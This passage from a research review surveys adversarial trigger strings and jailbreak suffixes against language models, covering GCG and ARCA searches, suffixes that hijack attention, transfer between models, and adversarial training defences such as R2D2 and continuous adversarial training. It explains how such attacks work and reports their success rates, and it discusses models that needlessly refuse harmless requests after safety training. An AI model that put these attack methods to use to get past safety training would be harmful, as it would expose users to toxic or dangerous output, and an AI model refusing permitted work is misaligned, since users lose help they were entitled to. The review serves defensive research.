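Deleting and shuffling tokens had much the same effect on ordinary prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of the tokens in these prompts without changing the continuation, often leaving something close to a list of words, and shuffling the remaining tokens was just as destructive. They infer that the nonsense strings work through the same processes as normal language. This may hold less well for chatbots. Almost every token was needed on the only one of their six models trained to follow instructions,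 where they could shorten just 27% of the strings, by 0.4 tokens on average.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether nonsense can carry detailed information. They used a search based on GCG to turn short texts into noisy strings from which Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B could recover the original. They gave the strings to these and other models and asked ordinary questions about the content. One set of texts described invented things, so the models couldn't answer from memory, and the other consisted of simple maths problems. For comparison, they shuffled the original words and inserted exclamation marks.

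| Average accuracy | Original | Shuffled | Searched string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, two models used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts, five other models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Maths problems, two models used in the search | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Maths problems, five other models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The shuffled texts contain all the original words, so on the five other models keywords alone account for about half of the original accuracy on invented facts and less than a third on maths. The search added 26 and 27 percentage points, which must have come from the arrangement of the words and the extra tokens. When Duan and colleagues deleted tokens one at a time, those from the original text usually affected the model's internal state most, which suggests the model filters out much of the noise.

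These strings are closer to badly scrambled English than to a private language. They keep many of the original words, and banning those words made the results much worse. The finding therefore applies less directly to toxic triggers, which may share few words with their targets.

Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on 1,000 instructions in nonsense form, paired with the original answers. A judge model rated these models' replies better in 47% to 52% of comparisons with models trained on the normal instructions. Models trained on random tokens did far worse. In another test, training on nonsense maths problems raised accuracy on new nonsense problems to 32%, compared with 21% after training on the normal versions. Different nonsense strings must therefore have something in common that a model can learn, which would not be the case if they were pure accidents.

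### Suffixes that drown out the request

Strings that attack aligned models also seem to work by controlling what information reaches the fixed formatting tokens just before the model's reply. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied 1,200 nonsense suffixes for a small chat model, Gemma 2 2B. In successful attacks, the suffix supplied most of the information reaching those tokens in the later layers, and the harmful request supplied very little. Suffixes that worked on more requests dominated more strongly. Blocking the flow of information from the suffix to those tokens made nearly every successful attack fail. Weakening it at least halved the attacks' success and barely affected ordinary use.

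In this case the suffix may not need to mean anything, because it works by crowding out the request. This mechanism doesn't fit either of the two readings well. It isn't a one-off accident, because many different suffixes share it, and it reveals a flaw in how the model handles prompts rather than an association with toxic content. It can't explain the 2019 trigger in the same way, because GPT-2 had no safety training to get around.

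*FlipJev* (2026) examines why suffixes change the answers of Jev, a model that makes decisions about documents. Jev might be following the suffixes as commands, or particular words in them might push its answer one way regardless of what the suffixes tell it to do. The suffixes changed Jev's answer on 122 of 264 new documents. If Jev was following commands, adding a "boundary instruction" should have reduced this number, but it rose to 155. Some suffixes that worked for one answer format never worked for another. Both results favour the second explanation, that the suffixes work through surface word patterns. Jev presumably learned these patterns, but a person wouldn't necessarily recognise them as reasons.

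### An experiment that would separate the two readings

Most of this evidence favours learned patterns as the explanation, at least for the part of a string that sets the subject. The filler tokens, and those that help only on the attacked model, look more accidental. But nearly all the studies examine finished strings on fully trained models, so they can't show where the effect came from.

To test whether a trigger depends on the training text associated with it, researchers can remove that text, retrain the model and see whether the trigger still works. The experiment needs two controls, because any retraining changes the weights and could also destroy a trigger that works by accident.

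| Retrained model | Prediction if the trigger exploits a learned association | Prediction if it is an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, different random starting weights | Mostly still works | Fails |
| Same amount of unrelated text removed | Mostly still works | Fails |
| Associated text removed | Fails | Fails |

The researchers should also run a new search on each model, because the old string's fragile filler tokens might stop working even if the model still has the learned association. If learned associations matter, new triggers should become harder to find only when the associated text is removed from the training data. The smaller Pythia models would be practical for this test because their training data are public and the smallest has only 70 million parameters.

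Cherepanova and Zou came closest to this with a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. New searches found strings that made the original model write 66% of 60 sentences about the books, and the fine-tuned model 36%. This suggests that strings are easier to find when a model has learned about the subject. But the fine-tuned model may have kept some knowledge that a model never trained on the books would lack. The fine-tuning may also have made the model harder to steer in general. Cherepanova and Zou didn't report how often the search elicited unrelated sentences from the fine-tuned model, so their results don't rule this out.

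## Whether training on found strings protects against new ones

If triggers exploit patterns that a model has learned, training against some of them should weaken others that rely on the same patterns. He and Glass saw this in their technical-support model, where training on one list of insults also removed most of the successful triggers for another list. But they retested with the same search that had found the training strings. A developer also needs to know whether the protection extends to ordinary messages and whether training on natural triggers would have worked better.

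Most of the evidence comes from four studies. Wichers and colleagues retrained LaMDA on prompts their own search had found. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on chat models, includes a method called R2D2 that trains a 7-billion-parameter model against GCG strings. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues trained models against attacks found by searching over embeddings instead of tokens, which they call continuous adversarial training. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* retrained a film-review classifier on its triggers.

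| Training negatives | Retested on nonsense | Retested on natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense strings or perturbed embeddings | Large reductions. Unsafe replies from LaMDA fell from 12% to 2% under one search and from 57% to 10% under another. GCG's success rate fell from 69.5% to 5.5% with R2D2. | Mixed results on harmful requests. The success rate of PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, fell from 58.8% to 48% with R2D2 and from 87.5% to 10% with continuous training. No result found for toxic replies to innocent questions. |
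| Natural triggers from a search | No result found for models that write text. A film-review classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 3% to 49%. | No result found. |

Someone may have run the tests marked "no result found". The lower row excludes training on comments written by people, as in the experiments by Adolphs and colleagues, because those examples did not come from a search.

### Retraining LaMDA on found prompts

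Wichers and colleagues collected the 224 prompts that had drawn the most unsafe replies in earlier runs of two searches, the plain method and the response-only variant. They used DPO to make unsafe replies to these prompts less likely, then ran both searches again on the retrained model.

| Judge | Plain search, before and after | Response-only search, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Larger classifier, reply only | 12%, 2% | 57%, 10% |
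| Larger classifier, prompt and reply | 33%, 2% | 42%, 11% |
| Perspective API | 14%, 3% | 21%, 8% |

The second round of searches started from scratch, so the model had learned to do more than avoid 224 particular inputs. The scores from all three judges also changed in the same direction, which makes it less likely that the model only learned to score well on one classifier.

However, Wichers and colleagues retested the retrained model only with the two search methods that had produced its training prompts. They had tried 500 to 1,000 settings per method on the original model but report no new tuning for the retrained one, so a search tuned to the retrained model might find more prompts that elicit toxic text.

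They did not try ordinary prompts on the retrained model or check whether it could still hold a conversation. A model that answered every message with the same bland sentence would have scored 0% in this test. They had suitable prompts, since elsewhere in the paper they use 200 messages that people wrote to provoke a chatbot.

They did send those messages to their safer LaMDA, which was trained on human raters' data instead of found prompts. The share of messages that drew an unsafe reply fell from 4% to 1%, while the share that Perspective API flagged rose from 8% to 9%. With so few failures at the start, 200 messages can't show much. The human-rated data gave more protection than the found prompts did against the response-only search (3% unsafe compared with 10%), but they gave none against the plain search. The two training sets differ in more than their source, so the comparison is rough.

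### Adversarial training with GCG strings

R2D2 applies the loop from He and Glass's negative training to a chat model. Its main problem is speed, because GCG needed 20 minutes on an A100 to produce one string for a 7-billion-parameter model. *HarmBench* therefore keeps a pool of 180 prompts, each with a harmful target reply, and improves them a little at a time. One training step works as follows:

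1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and run five GCG steps on each, so that its target becomes more probable under the current weights.
2. Change the weights to make the target less likely after the prompt and a fixed refusal more likely.
3. In the same update, train on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

After every 50 updates, the method resets a fifth of the pool so that the strings stay varied. The loss for one prompt x, with target t and refusal r, is

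L = −log(1 − P(t | x)) − log P(r | x)

to which the method adds the usual loss on ordinary conversations. The first term is the unlikelihood loss, applied to the probability of the whole target instead of each token. The second term specifies what the model should write instead, which He and Glass's method left open. The full run of 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s.

The researchers started from the base model Mistral 7B and compared the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, a chat model that other developers had built from the same base without training it to avoid harmful output. The table shows how often each model gave harmful help when attacked.

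| Attack | Kind of text | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Nonsense string | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt | Nonsense string | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| 2019 trigger search | Nonsense string | 62.3% | 0% |
| GBDA | Nonsense string | 62.8% | 0.2% |
| Jailbreaks from the internet | Written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | Evolved from handwritten jailbreaks | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | Fluent prompt by a language model | 58.8% | 48.0% |
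| TAP, a branching version of PAIR | Fluent prompt by a language model | 66.5% | 60.8% |

The results for the older searches are less impressive than they look. Zephyr complied with about two thirds of the requests when the researchers simply asked, so AutoPrompt, GBDA and the 2019 search added nothing. Their success rates fell on R2D2 mainly because it had learned to refuse. GCG is a fairer test because it can break models that refuse. It succeeded 32.5% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, about six times its rate on R2D2.

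The R2D2 model also refused GCG prompts more often than plain requests. Plain requests succeeded 14.2% of the time, and requests with a GCG string optimised to break the model succeeded 5.5% of the time. Most of the gap comes from requests that include a supporting passage, which succeeded 48% of the time without a GCG string and 21% with one. The model likely learned to refuse nonsense because its training paired every nonsense string with a refusal. If so, R2D2 works partly like a perplexity filter built into the weights, which would help explain why it does so little against PAIR and TAP.

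*HarmBench* concludes that developers may need to train against several kinds of attack. Its evidence bears only indirectly on toxic text, because it measures compliance with harmful requests. Helping a user who asks how to carry out a cyberattack is a different problem from insulting a user who asks an innocent question.

### Needless refusals

At first, R2D2 seemed to make the model only slightly less capable. It scored 6.0 out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model.

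Xhonneux and colleagues found a larger loss of usefulness when they wrote 40 harmless requests, such as a command to tell a story, in the style of the benchmark's harmful ones. Zephyr answered all of them and the R2D2 model answered 42.5%. The R2D2 model also refused 308 of 5,700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Zephyr refused none. MMLU scores usually hide such refusals because testers run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks the user's turn. Safety tests normally use the template. A model can therefore appear safe with the template and useful without it, even if it is not both safe and useful in either setting.

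The researchers traced the refusals to phrasing. Most harmful requests in the training data are commands, and R2D2 had learned in part to refuse commands. It would tell a story if asked politely. When the researchers reworded harmful requests politely, 12.5% succeeded against R2D2, compared with 52.5% against Zephyr, so R2D2 had learned something about the content too.

A model that refuses more than half of harmless commands will lower the success rate of nearly any attack. Part of R2D2's protection is therefore less valuable than the attack success rates suggest, and Wichers and colleagues' test needed a measure of usefulness for the same reason.

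### Continuous adversarial training

Continuous training skips the token search. For a harmful request x, the method adds a small change δ to the embedding of every token, chosen to make the harmful reply y as likely as possible:

δ* = the δ that maximises log P(y | E(x) + δ), with each token's change no longer than ε

E(x) stands for the request's embeddings. The method takes ten gradient steps to find δ*, then updates the weights to lower

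−log P(r | E(x) + δ*) + log P(y | E(x) + δ*)

where r is the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that." For Mistral, ε was 5% of the average length of an embedding. No user can type the result, but for training this doesn't matter, provided that resistance to the perturbations carries over to real tokens.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested two versions. CAT mixes in seven ordinary conversations for every harmful example. CAPO needs no ordinary conversations, because it uses IPO, a relative of DPO that keeps the model close to its starting point. It compares how far the refusal and the harmful reply have moved from their original probabilities:

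h = log [P(r | E(x) + δ*) / P₀(r | x)] − log [P(y | E(x) + δ*) / P₀(y | x)]

P₀ is the original model, which is given the request without the perturbation. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β at 0.25, the loss is lowest when h is 2, which means training has multiplied the odds of the refusal by e², or about 7.4. The loss rises again when h exceeds 2, so training does not keep making refusals more likely.

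The CAT researchers call their loss an unlikelihood loss, but it directly lowers the log-probability of the bad reply, as He and Glass's loss did. The CAT researchers also tried the version with log(1 − P) and could not find a setting that left the model both robust and useful, perhaps because this loss has little effect on replies that are already unlikely. R2D2 uses this version, so once the target has become improbable, most of the training effect probably comes from the refusal term.

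The direct loss had the opposite problem in early runs, where it dominated training and models stopped answering harmless requests. CAT therefore has a cut-off beyond which this loss barely changes the model, much like the stopping rule in He and Glass's loop.

Finding one perturbation takes 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for a string in R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a whole R2D2 training run needs 299 times as many passes as CAPO and about 700 times as many as CAT. They assume 2,000 updates for R2D2, but *HarmBench* reports 500, which would lower the ratios to about 75 and 177.

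The next table gives success rates before and after training. The tests used 40 harmful requests, so one request is worth 2.5 percentage points.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 75%, 0% | 60%, 0% | 87.5%, 60% | 100%, 42.5% | 7.3, 5.7 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75%, 5% | 60%, 0% | 87.5%, 10% | 100%, 99% | 7.3, 5.5 |
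| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5%, 17.5% | 65%, 0% | 90%, 77.5% | 100%, 100% | 6.7, 5.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAT | 25%, 5% | 12.5%, 2.5% | 40%, 40% | 97.5%, 65% | 8.1, 7.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAPO | 25%, 0% | 12.5%, 0% | 40%, 0% | 97.5%, 90% | 8.1, 7.5 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70%, 17.5% | 12.5%, 5% | 27.5%, 12.5% | 100%, 100% | 5.8, 4.6 |

The paper's text gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 40%, not 60%, but CAT does much better than R2D2 on Zephyr by either figure. CAT also avoids most of the needless refusals.

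GCG's success rate fell sharply on every model, although continuous training had not included any GCG strings. This is better evidence of generalisation than a retest with the search used in training. Results on fluent prompts varied widely between models. Zephyr and this Mistral chat model share a base model, yet after CAT, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests to one and 77.5% to the other. With CAT, the success rate of polite requests fell from 52.5% to 0% on Zephyr and from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral, but with CAPO it rose from 5% to 10% on Gemma.

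Xhonneux and colleagues also ran a control that the other studies lack. They repeated the preference training on Gemma and Phi-3 without perturbing the embeddings, and GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points, down on one model and up on the other. Training the models to refuse therefore doesn't by itself explain the protection against nonsense strings. It may still explain some of the improvement on fluent prompts, because they did not report PAIR's success rate in this control.

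The training kept small perturbations of the input from eliciting the harmful replies, but when the researchers let the perturbations grow without bound, they could still make every trained model give them.

### Why perturbed embeddings protect against strings

Real tokens lie far apart, so it isn't obvious that training on small shifts in embeddings should prepare a model for them. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for a linear transformer, a much simpler version of the network behind language models, which has to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. An attacker alters some of the examples, and Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the radius ε used in training grows.

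The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. If the matrix stretches a direction strongly, a small change to the input becomes a large change to the embedding and may fall outside the radius that the training covered. The bound is low when the singular values are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore add to CAT a penalty on the variance of the singular values, and report a better balance of robustness and usefulness across six language models and six attacks. The proof covers linear regression, so for chatbots it makes the transfer from embeddings to tokens plausible but does not establish it.

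According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), MixAT, a 2025 method, adds some token attacks to the embedding attacks used in training and takes about as long as CAT. The paper's own method, WARDEN, keeps the embedding attacks but gives more weight to the examples the model handles worst.

### Short strings in training, long ones in the attack

Longer strings make stronger attacks but take longer to find. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on short strings protects it against longer ones. They trained five chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with strings of up to 120 tokens.

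Their theory, which also uses linear transformers, gives an error bound that depends on

√(attack length) / (training length)

Doubling the length of the training strings should therefore offset a fourfold increase in attack length. In the experiments, this ratio correlated strongly with GCG's success rate on all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. Training on 20-token strings reduced the success of every string attack by at least 30%, including those with 120 tokens. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token strings.

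The team also tested the trained models against string searches that it had not used in training, and the protection extended to them unevenly. Two of these searches, AmpleGCG and a gradient-based method also called AutoDAN, almost never succeeded. Two others, BEAST and GCQ, still succeeded sometimes, and on some models the ratio no longer predicted how often.

The tests with fluent prompts are the most useful part of the study for this question. The table shows PAIR's success rate by the length of the training strings.

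| Model | No training | 5 tokens | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 50% | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71% | 20% | 17% | 25% | 19% | 24% | 26% |

Training on nonsense strings made both models much more resistant to readable attacks, which supports He and Glass's hope. But the shortest strings produced almost all of the gain, and longer ones added nothing beyond chance variation. If the models were learning about readable attacks from the nonsense, more of it should have helped. They may instead have learned from the harmful requests the strings were attached to, since every training example taught them to refuse one. Fu and colleagues didn't train a model on the same requests without the strings, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

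Training on longer strings did help against DeepInception, an attack that doesn't use searched strings. Its success rate on Vicuna fell from 76% to 39% with 5-token strings, to 15% with 10 and to 0% with 20. How training on nonsense strings affects natural-language attacks seems to depend on the attack.

The loss raised the probability of a refusal after each string but had no term that lowered the probability of the harmful reply, so these models did not learn from training negatives in the strict sense. The results therefore show what the strings contribute as inputs, but not whether lowering the probability of harmful replies adds any protection. The training also made the models somewhat less useful, though most still produced replies about as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model that is a low standard for a chatbot.

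### Larger models and cheaper training

There is little evidence on how the protection changes with model size. *HarmBench* found no link between size and robustness within six families of models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but those models had only their developers' usual training. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of adversarial training on models of three sizes. They turned each model into a film-review classifier and measured how often a GCG string changed its answer. One method, latent adversarial training (LAT), perturbs the model's internal state at a middle layer instead of its embeddings.

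| GCG success rate | Pythia 1.4B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| R2D2 | 19% | 35% | 58% |
| CAT | 19% | 35% | 8% |
| LAT | 14% | 10% | 2% |
| Low-rank method with a surrogate | 33% | 26% | 15% |

R2D2, which trains on token strings, protected the largest model least, while LAT protected it best. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the three models come from different families and R2D2 might have improved with more rounds. R2D2 already used the most computation, with each step taking about 6 times as much as a step of LAT on Pythia and 22 times as much on Llama.

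The last row shows the team's own method, which saves computation in two ways. It freezes the model and trains only a small correction to its internal state at the last 20 token positions, with at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model. It also computes the perturbations on a surrogate, a copy of the model without a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward layers. With both changes, the method used 29.6% less computation per step than LAT but gave weaker protection.

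The results depended heavily on which neurons the surrogate kept. When it kept those that most affected the loss, GCG later succeeded against the Pythia model 33% of the time. When a random quarter of the neurons was removed instead, GCG succeeded 95% of the time, almost as often as with no defence. Removing half the neurons led to an 89% success rate, even when the surrogate kept those that most affected the loss. Perturbations that work on a poor copy apparently don't work on the real model, so training on them does little to make it more robust. Training on old trigger strings that no longer work on the model probably also helps very little, which is a reason to keep searching for new ones as the weights change.

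### Training a classifier on triggers

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* comes closest to testing natural triggers as training data. Its search favours triggers with common grammatical patterns and low perplexity. After each search, the team added the triggers to the start of training reviews, kept the correct labels and retrained the classifier. They repeated this for 100 rounds, which took about two hours.

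At the start, the classifier got 82% of ordinary reviews right, but only 3% of negative reviews with a trigger in front. After training only on reviews with triggers, it got 84% of ordinary reviews and 49% of negative reviews with triggers right. The paper's abstract gives the improvement under attack as 12% to 48%. Mixing in the original reviews raised accuracy under attack to only 33%. After 20 rounds, accuracy under attack had reached only 11% to 23%, depending on the settings, as we would expect if a model has many effective triggers.

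The paper describes the training triggers as products of its own method and uses the 2019 search for the attack. This is a weak test of whether training on natural-sounding triggers protects against nonsensical ones, because on film reviews the 2019 search also returns words that a critic might use, such as "captivating", so the two kinds of trigger look much alike. The classifier also learned to give the right answer despite a trigger, which is easier than learning never to write something.

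### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured whether training on nonsense strings makes a model less likely to insult someone who asks an ordinary question. In He and Glass's small models, the most likely replies to ordinary inputs hardly changed, which suggests the effect is small. Fu and colleagues' results with PAIR suggest a larger effect, but PAIR's prompts ask for help with something harmful rather than ordinary questions.

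Researchers could settle the question by choosing one list of toxic replies and training four copies of the same chat model with the same loss and number of examples. The first copy would train on nonsense triggers for those replies, and the second on natural triggers for them. The third would train on the same replies after ordinary questions that did not come from a search, and the fourth only on ordinary conversations. Most existing work lacks a control like the third copy, which would show how much of any improvement comes from penalising the replies, whatever the input.

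The researchers would then attack every copy with a search not used in the training, and ask it ordinary user questions. They would also count refusals of harmless requests, because a copy that refused everything would otherwise score well. If 1% of replies to the ordinary questions were toxic before training and 0.5% afterwards, the researchers would need about 4,700 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

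If the first copy gave fewer toxic replies to ordinary questions than the third, He and Glass would be right that training on nonsense strings can improve a model's behavior in normal conversation. If it improved only against nonsense strings, the training would have fixed only the model's brittleness to them. The second copy would show whether readable triggers help enough to justify the extra work of finding them.

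## Whether the strings work on other models and on aligned chatbots

A string that makes only one model write insults matters mainly to that model's developer, who can train the model against it, and the flaw may disappear in the next version even without a fix. A string that works on many models is more likely to exploit something they all learned. It is also more dangerous, because an attacker can use it against a chatbot whose weights are secret.

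### Early transfer figures

Wallace and colleagues also tested their GPT-2 trigger for racist text on a 345-million-parameter version, about three times as large as the one they had used to find the trigger. The larger model wrote explicitly racist text 58% of the time, compared with 63% for the smaller one, and its text was more fluent. The trigger transferred well, but the test was fairly easy because OpenAI trained both versions on the same web pages, so they had the chance to learn the same associations.

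Shared training data probably also explains the transfer between classifiers. Wallace and colleagues searched for one-word triggers on two classifiers trained on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, and tested them on a third. Adding "nobody" cut the third classifier's accuracy from 91% to 0.5% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. On average, the five triggers for such pairs did slightly more damage to this classifier than to the two used in the search.

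Triggers that make a reading-comprehension model pick a false answer transferred less well. The table shows their average success on three other models. For the last column, Wallace and colleagues ran the search on two copies of the original model trained from different random starting points.

| Question | Model used in the search | Other models, search on one copy | Other models, search on two copies |
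|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Who | 48.3% | 13.8% | 23.2% |
| When | 44.0% | 23.4% | 22.8% |
| Where | 46.7% | 8.2% | 17.8% |

Searching on two copies improved transfer for "who" and "where" questions, presumably because the trigger was no longer fitted to the quirks of one set of weights. It made no real difference for "when" questions, and it returned the same trigger for "why" questions as searching on one copy. Success rates also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. The "why" trigger succeeded 50% of the time on one of the other models and 14% on another.

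Jones and colleagues tested whether prompts found with ARCA on GPT-2 also work on GPT-3, a much larger model. They used 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 completes with a two-token toxic comment. For half of the prompts, GPT-3 wrote the same first token as GPT-2, and for a fifth it wrote something toxic. Sometimes GPT-3 expressed the same content in different words. After one prompt about a politician, for example, both models accused him of the same crime.

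It is hard to say how much of that fifth comes from the search, because many of ARCA's published prompts already contain insults or loaded words, which would make any language model more likely to produce abuse.

### Toxic text from chat models

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, asked whether the same searches could make a chatbot write toxic text. Chatbots are harder to attack in this way because of how chat software formats a conversation. It puts a fixed marker in front of each turn, and the last thing the model reads before replying is the marker that opens its own turn. Users control what is in their messages, but they can't change or remove this marker. The search therefore has to raise

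p(toxic reply | earlier conversation, user's message with the trigger, marker)

In the original ARCA tests, the last token of the prompt came directly before the output, so the search could pick a token that often precedes the insult in ordinary text. Rakotonirina and colleagues later found that the last token of a nonsense string matters more than any other. In a chat, the marker comes between the trigger and the reply, so the trigger has to influence the reply from further back. Chat training has also trained the model to follow the marker with a helpful answer. Carlini and colleagues point out that the easier setting still exists in some products, such as code completion tools.

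They tested ARCA and GBDA, the search based on the Gumbel-softmax trick, on three models. GPT-2 had no chat training, a version of LLaMA had chat training but no alignment, and Vicuna had fine-tuning meant to prevent toxic replies. Each test started with a harmless conversation. The search chose up to 30 tokens before or after the user's question to elicit a toxic phrase of one to three tokens from Jones and colleagues' list. An attack succeeded if the phrase appeared in the reply.

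| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Carlini and colleagues describe both methods as largely ineffective, which is true of GBDA and of ARCA on Vicuna. But ARCA did well on GPT-2 and on LLaMA when the string came after the question. The effect of alignment is also less clear than the Vicuna row suggests. ARCA succeeded far less often on Vicuna than on LLaMA when the string came after the question, but it almost always failed on both when the string came before, so the string's distance from the model's output was enough on its own to make the attack fail.

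Even some of the successes were doubtful. In one, Vicuna wrote the obscenity and then explained that it was joking and was programmed to be polite. A test that only checks for a phrase counts this as a toxic reply.

### Failed searches as evidence of safety

Vicuna may have resisted because no 30-token string could make it write the phrases, or because the searches were too weak to find one. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built tests they knew had a solution.

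Carlini and colleagues took short pieces of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million token strings in front of each one, and recorded which token GPT-2 wrote next. For some pieces the next token is nearly always the same. After "Barack", GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama", but it may close a bracket instead if the earlier text opened one before the name. They chose continuations with a probability of about one in a million and tested whether each search method could find a string that produced them. Brute force had already found such a string, so any failure was due to the search method.

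ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. When the searches could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution, the rates rose to 30.6% and 9.5%. The target tokens were harmless. The team didn't repeat the tests on a chat model because brute force takes too much computation.

A failed search is very weak evidence of safety when the success rate is this low. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that some string makes the model write a certain insult. If ARCA finds 11% of the strings that exist, a failed search should lower the developer's estimate only to 0.445 / (0.445 + 0.5), or 47%. Carlini and colleagues therefore say that the failure of current attacks does not prove that a model stays aligned when someone is trying to break it.

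They also attacked models that accept images, where the search is much easier because it can adjust each pixel by a small amount. This attack made all four models tested write the chosen toxic phrases every time. One model answered a request for a vile letter to a neighbour with a polite complaint, but wrote a stream of abuse when the altered image was included.

The image attack succeeded because the language model receives an image as a series of embeddings, and some embeddings lead to toxic text despite the alignment training. From this and the failed tests, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would also succeed. That doesn't necessarily follow, because in He and Glass's experiments with continuous relaxation, embeddings that produced malicious replies stopped working when the researchers rounded them to real words.

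The conjecture was right in this case, and ARCA's 8% was due more to ARCA's weakness as an attack than to Vicuna's robustness. Zou and colleagues published GCG the same year, and in Cherepanova and Zou's later tests, GCG made a version of Vicuna write 81% of a list of harmful sentences word for word.

### Transfer between thirteen open models

Zou and colleagues also reported that GCG strings found on open models worked on commercial chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many people concluded from this that such strings transfer to almost any model. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024, since retitled) tested this on 13 open models.

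They used GCG to find 20-token triggers that would make a model comply with 25 harmful requests, and let each search run for up to 24 hours. They repeated every search three times. Their measure of success was

gain = share of harmful replies with the trigger − share without it

with negative values counted as zero. Subtracting the second share matters because some models comply with harmful requests anyway. A classifier judged the replies, whereas Zou and colleagues had looked for set phrases.

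Meade and colleagues first searched for triggers on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models as Zou and colleagues. The triggers transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B, but the average gain on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling was zero. The developers of these three families had used preference training for safety, either DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its replies.

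Searching for triggers directly on the preference-trained models also worked poorly. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the average gain was 4 percentage points, or one request in 25. Two of the three triggers elicited nothing harmful, so the third must have worked on about three requests in 25. Triggers did not transfer reliably between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, although these are as closely related as the two versions of GPT-2 in the 2019 test.

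Other developers align a model by fine-tuning it on examples of good replies, without comparing better and worse ones. Meade and colleagues measured how often seven models gave harmful replies when nobody attacked them. They used five sets of requests, one of which contains 178 requests for hate speech.

| Model | Alignment method | Harmful replies, average of five sets | Harmful replies, hate-speech set |
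|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | Preference training | 0% | 0% |
| Starling 7B | Preference training | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the chat model's replies | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 0% |
| Saferpaca 7B | Fine-tuning | 2.1% | 0% |
| SelfAlign 7B | Fine-tuning | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | Fine-tuning | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| Koala 7B | Fine-tuning | 20.4% | 14.0% |

Some of the fine-tuned models scored as well as the preference-trained ones on these figures but were much weaker under attack. GCG broke most of them within the first few steps of a search, and triggers from other models transferred to them more often. The model fine-tuned on Llama 2 chat's replies refused almost as consistently as the original but was easier to attack.

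Triggers found on fine-tuned models also worked on requests not used in the search. They increased harmful replies to the hate-speech requests about as much as to requests on other subjects. A string can therefore be universal in the sense that it works with many inputs to one model, and still fail on other models.

The study gives weaker evidence that preference training itself protects the models. The groups probably differ in the amount of safety training they received as well as the type. Saferpaca, for example, had only a few hundred safety examples. OpenChat, which had no preference training for safety, also resisted the transferred triggers.

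Meade and colleagues' searches may also have missed good triggers. They looked for one string that works on 25 requests at once, which is harder than finding a separate string for each target. Cherepanova and Zou searched for separate strings and made the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 55% of their harmful sentences. Meade and colleagues also made only three attempts per search. If one trigger in ten transferred to a given model, all three would fail 73% of the time. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable triggers, not that none exist.

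They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put little weight on either result because a company can change a commercial model or filter its inputs without telling anyone.

### A larger study of transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests, which gave them 10,000 strings for each of four chat models. They then tested strings on requests and models other than the ones used to generate them.

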